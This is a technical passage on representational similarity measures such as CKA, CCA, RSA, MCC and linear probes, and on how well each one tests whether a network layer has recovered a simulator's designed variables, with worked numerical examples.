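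An extremely narrow bandwidth is even worse when the values are continuous, because each example then counts as similar only to itself, both in the layer and in the designed variables. The two kernel matrices are therefore almost identical, and CKA approaches 1 whatever the layer encodes.

At large bandwidths, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, measures the bandwidth σ in multiples of the median distance between examples and shows that the gap between the two indices shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The bandwidth needed for them to agree depends on the ratio of the largest distance to the median distance, so a data set with one very distant example needs a wider bandwidth. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they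 used the linear kernel by default. An experimenter who reports RBF CKA with a designed variable should give the bandwidth, and preferably the scores at several bandwidths.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA came from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. It compares tables of distances, where CKA compares tables of similarities. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, divide it into three steps, which carry over to a simulator as follows:

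1. Compute the distance between the layer's activations for every pair of examples. The resulting n × n table is the dissimilarity matrix. It is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal.
2. Compute a second table, the model matrix, from the designed variable, and correlate the two tables over their n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs.
3. If there are several candidate models, test which of them predicts the layer's distances best.

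For example, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used 96 images, half of them showing animate things, to compare computer vision models with a region of the brain's visual system. Each brain region or model yielded a 96 × 96 dissimilarity matrix, which covers 4,560 distinct pairs of images.

With one designed variable, the natural entry for a pair of examples in the model matrix is |zᵢ − zⱼ| or its square. If the variable is categorical, the entry is 0 when both examples are in the same category and 1 otherwise. With several variables, a researcher can use the distance between rows of Z, which again depends on each variable's units.

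Some standard distances do not work for a short list of variables. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares representations across networks, gives correlation distance and cosine distance as its example distances. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two rows. The correlation is undefined for rows of one number, and for rows of two numbers it is always 1 or −1, unless one of the rows is constant. Cosine distance between two single numbers depends only on whether they have the same sign. An experimenter can still use correlation distance for the layer and an ordinary difference for the model matrix, but correlation distance ignores any change that shifts all the units equally. If z only raises the output of every unit by the same amount, the correlation distance between two examples that differ only in z is 0, although a probe could read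 z from a single unit.

The researcher also has to choose how to compare the two tables. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, tie the choice to how much the model predicts:

- If the model predicts only the order of the distances, they recommend Spearman's rank correlation, or Kendall's τ-a if a model predicts ties, as a category does.
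- If differences between distances are meaningful, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is suitable.
- If a distance of zero is meaningful too, they use the cosine between the two lists of distances, which does not subtract the mean first.

In brain data, measurement noise makes the measured distance between even two identical patterns greater than zero. A Pearson correlation is unaffected by this if the noise adds the same amount to every distance. Most trained networks give identical activations each time they receive the same input, so this reason for preferring Pearson largely doesn't apply to them.

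The scale of the designed variable is another choice. An experimenter who built a simulator around a mass or a frequency could just as well have used its logarithm. For four examples with z equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8, the cells above the diagonal give the distances in z, and the cells below it give the distances in log₂ z.

| | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 4 | z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
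| z = 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| z = 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| z = 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If four examples have z values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the examples at 4 and 8 are further apart than those at 1 and 4 when measured in z, but closer together when measured in log₂ z. A layer with one unit that outputs log₂ z therefore has an RSA score, using Pearson correlation, of 1 against a model matrix built from log₂ z but only 0.81 against one built from z. Rank correlation does not solve the problem. It gives 0.77 against the z matrix, because taking logarithms changes the order of the distances even though it preserves the order of the examples. A linear probe that predicts z from the same unit has an R² of 0.92. If the z values were 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the Pearson score against the z matrix would drop to 0.51.

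As with CCA and the pendulum's angle, these scores reflect a difference of scale rather than a lost variable. If the claim includes a matching scale, the experimenter should choose the scale before computing any scores, because trying several model matrices and reporting the best one makes a high score easier to get.

### How RSA and CKA are related

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as an inner function that compares examples within one representation and an outer function that compares the resulting tables. CKA also fits this description, with a kernel as the inner function and normalised HSIC as the outer one.

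The connection is closer than a shared outline. The squared distance between two examples follows from their dot products:

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ·xᵢ + xⱼ·xⱼ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA is exactly RSA with squared Euclidean distances, if the distance tables are centred and then compared by cosine similarity. This holds because centring a table of squared distances gives the centred dot products multiplied by −2, and the factor cancels in the cosine similarity. RBF CKA is the same procedure with a distance that levels off for examples that are far apart.

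Most RSA studies do not centre their tables, which can greatly change the result. In the example where z is −1, 0 and 1 and the layer outputs z², the squared distances for the three pairs are 1, 4 and 1 in z and 1, 0 and 1 in the layer. Linear CKA is 0. The cosine between the uncentred distances is 1/3, which Williams gives as the lowest possible value for three points in a plane. The Pearson correlation is −1, because the pair furthest apart in z is the closest in the layer. To interpret an RSA score of 0.33, a reader therefore needs to know which distance the researchers used, how they compared the tables and whether they centred them.

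Diedrichsen and colleagues had already derived CKA from the cosine similarity between dissimilarity matrices. The entries of a dissimilarity matrix are not independent, since the distances from example 1 to examples 2 and 3 both depend on example 1. A plain cosine does not account for this dependence, so they derived how the errors in the distances vary together and corrected the cosine accordingly. With ordinary distance estimates, the corrected score equals linear CKA.

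In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) explain why such different procedures are related. They compare RSA with two other methods neuroscientists use to test which variables a brain region represents: encoding analysis, which predicts each unit's activity from the variables, and pattern component modelling, which computes how probable the observed activity is under each model. All three depend on the activity only through its second moment, the matrix of dot products between examples divided by the number of units. This matrix determines every distance between examples and, if the noise is Gaussian, how accurately a decoder could read out any variable.

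The second moment does not show which units encode which variables, or whether a variable is encoded by few units or many. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte say this can be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on what the researcher wants to know. It is a disadvantage for testing the claim that each designed variable has its own unit, because neither RSA with Euclidean distances nor CKA can provide evidence about that claim.

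The second moment, XXᵀ, determines how well a linear probe can fit any variable on the examples used, so it contains all the information needed to assess presence and completeness. Information is lost when an index reduces the comparison of two matrices to one number. Ordinary RSA loses about as much as CKA. If the 512 equal-variance directions are independent and have the same distribution, RSA with squared distances and a Pearson correlation also gives the perfectly encoded variable a score of about 0.044.

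### The layer-matching experiment

CKA became popular in machine learning largely because of an experiment Kornblith and colleagues published in 2019. By 2025, their method had over 1,600 citations, according to Williams.

They reasoned that if two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10. For each layer of each network, they used an index to pick the most similar layer in every other network, and counted how often the pick was the corresponding layer. They left out the final layer of class scores, which leaves nine layers, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

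They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers. They took activations from four places within each sublayer, so the table gives a range.

| Index | Convolutional networks: correct matches (%) | Transformers: correct matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
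| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA almost always found the right match, while the versions of CCA did little better than guessing or worse than guessing. CKA's accuracy depended heavily on normalisation. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without that step, found only 22.2% of the matches.

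Kornblith and colleagues attribute the difference to variance. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, whose size CCA ignores. But CKA's advantage did not carry over to the transformers, where every index did far better than chance and mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places. The usual summary that CKA passes this test and CCA fails it therefore holds only for the convolutional networks.

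The experiment is good evidence that CKA can match layers across small image classifiers of the same design, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a designed variable. Every comparison was between two wide layers, never between a layer and a short list of known variables. The test also used only the ranking of the scores, so an index could pass even if all its values were between 0.01 and 0.02.

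Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two of the convolutional networks shared were mainly those with the most variance. In the layer just before the class scores, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. An index can match layers using these high-variance shared directions alone, which explains CKA's success but is also a reason for caution. If one of the networks had lost a variable that occupied only a low-variance direction, its layers would probably still have matched.

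One result in the same paper comes closer to testing what a layer holds. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times deeper than the basic version and found that, by CKA, more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the image's class. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which fits the CKA result. But the class label is the one variable that training had pushed the network to make prominent. Training gives no such push for a designed variable that the task does not reward.

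## Matching an index's invariances to the claim

An index is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to a layer leaves the index unchanged, so the index cannot distinguish the original layer from the transformed one. CCA has more invariances than CKA, but this makes it neither better nor worse in general. The index should be invariant to the differences between the layer and the designed variables that the claim of recovery allows, and should change with those the claim rules out.

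### What leaves each index unchanged

The table covers transformations of the layer, with the designed variables Z held fixed. Uniform scaling multiplies every unit by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can mix and stretch the units in any way that another linear map can undo.

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two matrices after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each designed variable with a different unit to maximize the total absolute correlation, then averages the absolute correlations of those pairs.

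| Index | Reordering units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Invertible nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace | no |
| PWCCA, weights from the layer | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| PWCCA, weights from Z | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
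| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| RBF CKA | yes | yes | if the bandwidth follows the median distance | no | no |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | only after normalising both matrices | no | no |
| MCC, ordinary correlation | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| MCC, rank correlation | yes | no | yes | no | only if it acts on each unit separately |

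Kornblith and colleagues give most of the entries for the CCA and CKA families, and the rest follow from the formulas. PWCCA needs two rows because its weights can come from either the layer or Z. Weights from the layer depend on how the variance is spread over individual units, so a rotation changes them, while weights from Z do not depend on the layer's scale. The entry for probes assumes ordinary least squares. Many researchers penalise large weights, which a probe needs to read a low-variance direction, so a penalised probe is not invariant to linear maps.

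### Whether scale should count

Raghu and colleagues valued CCA's invariance to linear maps because it let them compare layers with no natural correspondence between units, such as layers of differently designed networks. Kornblith and colleagues also credit them with the argument that the next layer's weights can cancel an invertible linear map of the activations. In a standard network, the next layer starts by multiplying the activations X by a weight matrix W. If we replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, where A is an invertible matrix, the product stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from it.

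For example, suppose a layer has one unit for z₁ and one for z₂, each with variance 1. Multiplying the first unit's output by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change the network's outputs. The layer's mean CCA with Z stays at 1, but its linear CKA with Z falls from 1 to 0.71.

One of Kornblith and colleagues' two objections to invariance under invertible linear maps concerns very wide layers. If two layers have at least as many units as there are examples, and both have full rank, then some invertible linear map turns one into the other, so any index with this invariance must give both the same score. In a comparison with designed variables, the same problem occurs when a probe fits its training data perfectly, and it can be detected by scoring the probe on held-out examples.

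Their other objection is that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Suppose a linear readout learns from two uncorrelated directions with variances of 100 and 1, using a step size of 0.01 on half the mean squared error. The first step removes all the error along the first direction. Each step removes only 1% of the remaining error along the second, so halving that error takes 69 steps. Scale also seems to carry information in trained networks, since the large principal components were similar in the layer-matching experiment. An index invariant to linear maps gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their large components or only in their small ones.

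Kornblith and colleagues therefore prefer indices that are invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling. Rotation does not raise the same problem because, if the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of training trajectories.

The objection about training is a good one when the question is how two networks learned, or how quickly another network could learn from a layer. It is much weaker against a claim of presence or completeness. If a layer encodes z₂ exactly, a linear probe can read it whether its variance is 100 or 0.0001. Scale matters to recovery only if the claim includes prominence, for example that the designed variables have the same relative variances in the layer as in Z.

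As Kornblith and colleagues point out, no index can ignore both rotation and the separate scale of each unit while remaining sensitive to other invertible linear maps. Every invertible linear map consists of a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations), so an index that ignores rotations and stretches ignores all of these maps.

They also show that whitening both matrices first adds the missing invariance to an index such as CKA. Linear CKA then becomes the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by √(pd), where p is the number of units and d the number of designed variables. A 512-unit layer with no redundant units that encodes a single variable perfectly again scores only 0.044, because p is large.

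### The rule, and the classes it applies to

Klabunde and colleagues state the general rule that a measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the researcher considers representations equivalent. They give the example of a word embedding whose axes have meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating the embedding destroys those meanings, so an index that is invariant to rotation is unsuitable.

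For designed variables, the relevant equivalence class often comes from identifiability theory, which studies when a learner must recover the true variables and how much ambiguity remains. The strict class allows reordering and rescaling, and the loose one allows any invertible linear map. Joshi and colleagues describe a third standard class, which allows a separate invertible function for each variable. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider class that allows any smooth invertible map of all the variables together.

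| What the claim allows | A layer that qualifies | Indices with matching invariances |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling each variable | (−2z₂, 5z₁) | MCC with ordinary correlation |
| Reordering, and an invertible function of each variable | (z₂³, exp z₁) | MCC with rank correlation |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | layer A | linear CKA, RSA with Euclidean distance |
| Any invertible linear map | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 3z₂) | R² of a linear probe, CCA |
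| Any smooth invertible map | (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) | none in the table above |

CKA suits claims of recovery up to rotation and uniform scaling, which is not one of the three standard classes. An experimenter who reports CKA as evidence of recovery is therefore testing a claim that identifiability theorems do not usually make. This claim is stricter than recovery up to a linear map, because it fixes the relative scale of the variables, but looser than recovery up to reordering, because it allows rotation.

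An index with too many invariances gives false positives. Layer A scores 1 on both CCA and linear CKA, although each of its units mixes z₁ and z₂ equally. That score is misleading if the claim is that each variable has its own unit. MCC gives layer A about 0.71, because that is the highest correlation any unit has with either variable. An index with too few invariances gives false negatives, as when CKA fell to 0.71 after a rescaling that did not affect the network's outputs.

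For the widest class, all invertible maps, the experimenter needs a measure that does not assume a linear relationship. Mutual information, the amount that knowing the layer's activations reduces uncertainty about the variables, is unchanged by any invertible map. It is hard to estimate for a layer with many units, so a flexible nonlinear probe is more practical. But a flexible enough probe might compute the variables itself instead of reading them from the layer, which is the reason for preferring linear probes.

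An index's invariances must match the claim, but matching is not sufficient. It guarantees that layers the claim treats as equivalent get the same score, but it does not determine how other layers score. For example, mean CCA has the right invariances for a claim of recovery up to a linear map, yet it gives a perfect score to a one-unit layer that copies only one of ten variables.

The classes also assume that the layer has exactly as many units as designed variables, which is rarely true. Joshi and colleagues extend the definition by letting the experimenter select some units and ignore the rest. Layer B then qualifies even under the strictest class, since two of its three units are z₁ and z₂. MCC scores it 1. Linear CKA cannot ignore the noise unit and scores it near 0, although CKA has more invariances than MCC.

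### An angle stored as a point on a circle

When a layer stores the pendulum's angle θ as its sine and cosine, every linear index gives a false negative if the layer is compared with the raw angle. For θ uniformly distributed between −π and π, the calculated canonical correlation between the layer and θ is only 0.78.

The cosine is uncorrelated with θ, because it has the same value at θ and −θ. The best weighted sum is therefore just the sine. The covariance of θ and sin θ is 1, the variance of sin θ is 1/2 and the variance of θ is π²/3. The canonical correlation is:

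ρ = 1 / √(1/2 × π²/3) = √6/π ≈ 0.78

Linear CKA is lower still, at about 0.43. MCC also depends on where on the circle the experimenter chose to put the jump in the recorded angle. It is 0.78 if the angle jumps from π to −π, but moving the jump by an eighth of a turn lowers it to 0.55, because the best weighted sum is then an equal mix of the two units and MCC uses only one of them.

The loss comes almost entirely from the jump. Two nearly identical positions on either side of it have recorded angles that differ by almost 2π, and no weighted sum of the sine and cosine can reproduce that jump. If the pendulum swings no more than 30 degrees either side of vertical, the canonical correlation with the raw angle is above 0.999. The raw angle is therefore safe to use for small swings but not for a pendulum that goes all the way round.

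Listing the sine and cosine as the designed variables brings both CCA and linear CKA to 1. Another solution is to use RSA with a model matrix that contains the shorter distance around the circle between each pair of angles. The straight-line distance between two points on a circle always increases with that distance, so RSA with rank correlation gives a score of 1.

### When nearly equal outputs allow different representations

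For some networks, theory supports the class of linear maps. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that assign a vector f(x) to each input and a vector g(y) to each possible output. The probability of y given x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). This family includes many image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, where the outputs are the possible next words or word pieces.

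If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and the vectors of one of them span the whole space, then an invertible linear map connects the models' input vectors. This follows from an earlier theorem that Nielsen and colleagues restate and prove. This result gives experimenters a principled reason to use CCA on that layer, but not CKA, because two models with identical outputs can have very different scales.

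But no two trained networks have exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' input vectors can be far from any linear relationship even when their output distributions are arbitrarily close, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose a classifier has four equally common classes and places the inputs of each class in a tight cluster at the north, east, south or west point of a circle. Each class's output vector points towards its own cluster. A second classifier is identical except that the north and east classes have swapped positions and output vectors. Lengthening all the output vectors makes both classifiers more certain of the correct class, so their probabilities become almost equal, but it doesn't move the clusters.

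No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because the north and south clusters are opposite each other in the first classifier and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second they are neighbours. The canonical correlations between the two layers are approximately 1 and 0, so mean CCA is about 0.5. Linear CKA is also about 0.5. The classifiers agree on almost every prediction, but their representations are only moderately similar.

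The KL divergence does not reflect the difference because it gives little weight to unlikely outputs. When both classifiers are almost certain that an input belongs to the north class, the divergence hardly depends on which of the other three classes comes second. Nielsen and colleagues construct a different distance from the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that two models close by that distance must have similar representations up to a linear map.

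They also found substantial differences between the representations of some image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks tended to be closer under the new distance and to have more similar representations. The theorem shows that dissimilar pairs exist, not that they are common, and the CIFAR-10 result shows only that training sometimes produces them. An experimenter with a simulator still has to measure recovery up to a linear map, because low task error does not justify assuming it, even if a theorem guarantees it for a perfectly trained network.

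### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis that permits a much wider class of differences than linear maps.

They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

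- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A good measurement of either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no further information about the other.

The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. This is because everything the two parts have in common has to pass through the mediating latent, and a redundant latent is something they have in common. Two natural latents each satisfy both conditions, so each determines the other, and in this sense a natural latent is unique.

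The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell work through a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's result is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits. The reverse is not true, because the majority result does not mediate between the batches.

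*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to activations in a network that models rolls of a biased die. If the activity along some directions mediates between two batches of rolls, and either batch is enough to estimate that activity, then the activity and the die's bias approximately determine each other. A post introducing *Natural Latents* explains that the guarantee is cleanest for deterministic latents, which are exact functions of each part of the data. An earlier version of the work allowed latents some randomness and needed an awkward caveat throughout.

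"Determine each other" allows any relabelling that loses no information, whether or not it is smooth. Suppose a designed variable takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and a layer's only unit outputs 2, 4, 1 and 3 for those values. Each can be worked out from the other, so they are the same latent under the theorem. But their correlation is 0, and so are linear CKA, CCA and the R² of a linear probe. A low score on a linear index is therefore not evidence against the theorem. A high score supports something stronger than the theorem predicts, namely that the network also uses roughly the same coordinates as the experimenter.

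The theorem applies only if the designed variables are themselves natural latents, and they may not be. Wentworth and Lorell note that some systems have no natural latent. One of their examples of a natural latent is a quantity that stays constant while the rest of the system's state loses all trace of its starting point. In a simulator, a pole's length, which is fixed for a whole episode, would fit this description much better than its angle at one moment. An experimenter who wants to test the natural abstraction hypothesis should first check mediation and redundancy for each designed variable, which is easiest in a simulator.

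### How the standard recovery metrics fail

Joshi and colleagues tested whether common metrics measure recovery up to the class their users have in mind. Of the 62 recent papers they found on learning causal or independent variables, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI, a set of probe-based scores. From DCI, they examined DCI-D, the metric mentioned earlier that rewards a code when each unit helps predict at most one variable.

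The researchers sampled variables with a known structure and computed codes from them by formula instead of training networks, so any wrong score came from the metric. Some codes rescaled, distorted or linearly mixed the variables. Others dropped variables, repeated them, or spread each one over several units, for example by encoding an angle as its sine and cosine. One code was pure noise. The researchers then checked for four properties that a good metric should have.

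**Correlation between the variables should not change the score of a given code.** MCC fails this test because its score for a mixed code approaches 1 as the correlation strengthens. DCI-D has the opposite problem and gives scores near 0 to mixed codes that have lost no information about the variables. The R² of a given code does not change with the correlation.

**Leaving a variable out of the code should lower the score unless the variable is redundant.** MCC averages only matched pairs, so a code that keeps one variable out of ten still gets a perfect score. The paper's summary of this test says DCI-D also gives such a code a perfect score, but its detailed results show DCI-D declining steadily. R² falls in proportion to the number of independent variables lost. R² and DCI-D both account for a redundant variable that depends on one other variable, such as z₂ = z₁³, but none of the metrics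 accounts for one that depends on two others jointly.

**Extra units should not change a metric's score if they leave recovery unchanged.** MCC, DCI-D and R² each fail for some codes. MCC fell from about 0.85 when each variable was spread over two units to about 0.65 when it was spread over ten. DCI-D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as a linearly mixed code grew from 1.5 to ten units per variable, though it stayed equally mixed. R² collapsed on a code that combined distorted copies of the variables with nonlinear functions of several variables.

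**A code of pure noise should have a score near 0.** R² meets this requirement, but MCC reached 0.83 in one condition with half as many units as examples. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of units exceeds a tenth of the number of examples, but that ratio is a rough guide at best. By their approximation, the chance score grows as √(2 log m / n) for m units and n examples. With 500 units and 1,000 examples, also a ratio of one half, this is only about 0.11, so a score of 0.83 presumably requires a far smaller sample.

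The study did not centre on CCA or CKA, but their formulas show which failures also apply to them. Like MCC, mean CCA does not detect lost variables when the layer has fewer dimensions than Z. Linear CKA does better because it falls as variables are lost, though more slowly than R². If a layer copies k of d independent, standardised variables and contains nothing else, CKA is √(k/d). This gives 0.95 for nine variables out of ten and 0.32 for one, compared with R² values of 0.9 and 0.1.

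Extra units are a bigger problem for CKA than for the study's three metrics, MCC, R² and DCI-D. Of the ways to add units, only repeating some variables more often than others left those metrics stable, but it lowers CKA, as the layer with nine copies of z₁ and one of z₂ showed. Copies don't affect CCA. CKA also shares MCC's problem with correlated variables, since a linear mix of almost identical variables has nearly the same pairwise similarities as the variables themselves.

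## High-variance directions and outlying examples

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. A few of these directions, or even one extreme example, can therefore determine the score, whatever the rest of the layer encodes.

### Why large directions dominate

CKA is the cosine between the centred matrices XXᵀ and ZZᵀ, and each of these is a sum with one term per principal component. Let λᵢ be the variance of the layer's i-th component, and let uᵢ be that component's values on the n examples, scaled to length 1. Then:

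XXᵀ = n × (λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …)

The matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ, flattened into vectors, have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of XXᵀ is n² times the sum of the λᵢ², so component i accounts for λᵢ²/Σⱼλⱼ² of that squared length. A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another has 100 times its variance and 10,000 times its share.

This squaring has its full effect when both sides of the comparison have the same components, as two similar networks do. If we delete component i from a copy of a layer, CKA between the copy and the original is √(1 − λᵢ²/Σλ²). When the largest component has 50% of the variance and the deleted one has 5%, the score is at least 0.995, although the copy has lost everything the deleted component encoded.

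When CKA compares a network's representation with a set of designed variables, it weights each match by the variances in both, so a variable has little effect on the score if its variance is small in either.

### Layers B and C

In layer B, the units for z₁, z₂ and noise have variances of 1, 1 and 400. Its linear CKA with Z is:

(1×1 + 1×1) / (√(1² + 1² + 400²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 2/565.7 ≈ 0.0035

In layer C, the units for z₁ and noise have variances of 100 and 1, as do z₁ and z₂ in Z. The score is:

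(100×100) / (√(100² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 10,000/10,001 ≈ 0.9999

So the layer that holds both variables exactly scores almost 0, and the layer with no information about z₂ scores almost 1. The obvious thing to try is standardising the designed variables, either alone or along with the layer's units.

| Layer | Lowest probe R² | CKA, Z in raw units | CKA, Z standardised | CKA, Z and units standardised |
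|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.82 |
| C | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Standardising Z corrects most of the error in layer C's score, which falls to 0.71, because the experimenter's choice of units no longer determines which variable matters. It doesn't help with layer B, where the designed variables already had equal variances and the problem is in the layer itself.

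Standardising the layer's units as well ranks the three layers sensibly, but only because the noise in layer B has a unit to itself. If we rotate layer B so that the noise is spread equally over the three units, each unit has a variance of 134. Standardising then divides all three by the same number, and the score stays at 0.0035.

Standardising variables does not remove the correlation between them, so a high-variance direction can still dominate CKA. For example, if Z contains two standardised variables with a correlation of 0.9, its principal components are their sum and difference, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. A layer with a single unit that outputs the sum then has a CKA with Z of 1.9/√(1.9² + 0.1²), or 0.999, even though it has no information about the difference. Whitening Z, which also removes the correlation, lowers the score to 0.71.

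Even with independent, standardised variables and no noise, the size of the score is hard to interpret. A layer that copies nine variables out of ten scores √0.9, about 0.95. Now take a layer that copies all ten, but gives one of them a standard deviation 1.5 times as large as the others. Its variance is 2.25, and the score is:

(2.25 + 9) / (√(2.25² + 9) × √10) = 3/√10 = √0.9

The two scores are identical, so an experimenter who sees 0.95 cannot tell from the score alone whether a variable is missing or one is slightly more prominent than the rest.

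### Irrelevant noise

The weakness that Layer B illustrates also mattered in practice in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. The paper aimed to find new solutions to neuroscience tasks using recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step and carry a memory forward. It first trained a reference network in the usual way, then trained a second network with a penalty for similarity to the first.

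CKA would have been a poor penalty. The second network could have kept the reference solution in a small part of its activity and filled the rest with irrelevant activity, which would have lowered CKA without changing the solution. This is the situation behind the bound of about 0.07 on linear CKA mentioned earlier, where two networks share a five-dimensional signal, one of them also has strong noise, and there are 1,000 examples. In the same case, linear regression gives opposite results in its two directions:

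- A regression that predicts the noisy network from the reference has an R² of only about 0.005.
- A regression that predicts the reference from the noisy network has an R² of 1.

They penalised the R² for predicting the reference, and noted that CCA would also have closed the loophole with slightly more computation. In a test of recovery, the designed variables replace the reference, and the regression whose R² stays at 1 is a linear probe.

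The paper also states that this noise drives RSA down to the order of 1/P, where P is the number of examples and RSA means the cosine between uncentred tables of squared distances. That doesn't follow from its formula. Strong noise in a great many directions makes all pairs of examples about equally far apart, so the noisy network's table is nearly constant. Its cosine with the signal's table is then the average of the signal's squared distances divided by their root mean square. For five independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, this is √(5/7), or about 0.85, however many examples there are. Uncentred RSA therefore makes the opposite mistake, since it would give this layer 0.85 even if the signal were absent. Centring the tables or using the Pearson correlation brings the score down towards 0, as with CKA.

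### Features that a network learned equally well

Learned variables take up variance as well as noise, and a network can give very unequal amounts of variance to variables it has learned equally well. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy and hard features accounted for over 50% and about 5% of the last hidden layer's variance, respectively.

Learning the hard feature widened the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but Lampinen and colleagues found that the variance due to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

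They also checked that the network used both features. For each feature, they took the difference between the layer's predicted activity with the feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test example without changing its answer about the other, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected for a direction with less variance. In this network, variance reflected how far apart the two answers lay in activation space and did not indicate whether the network used the feature.

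Methods that keep only the highest-variance directions can miss such a feature entirely. The network's accuracy on the easy feature was perfect with only the top two principal components, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

The features' shares of variance give an estimate of their effect on CKA. Suppose the two features are principal components with exactly 50% and 5% of the variance, and the rest is spread thinly over many directions. If Z contains both features, standardised, CKA is 0.55/(√2 × √(0.5² + 0.05²)), or about 0.77. If the layer lost the hard feature, CKA would fall by less than 0.07, to about 0.71, even though that feature is one of the two designed variables.

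What decides a variable's share? Lampinen and colleagues identified several influences, some of which an experimenter could easily introduce by accident:

- **Learning order.** Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- **Frequency.** A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.
- **Position.** Transformers that reported features in sequence gave more variance to those they reported earlier.
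- **Number of values.** In sentences, the identity of a noun took up much more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

In a simulator, a collision flag that is rarely on could look much less prominent than a position, even if the network encodes both equally well.

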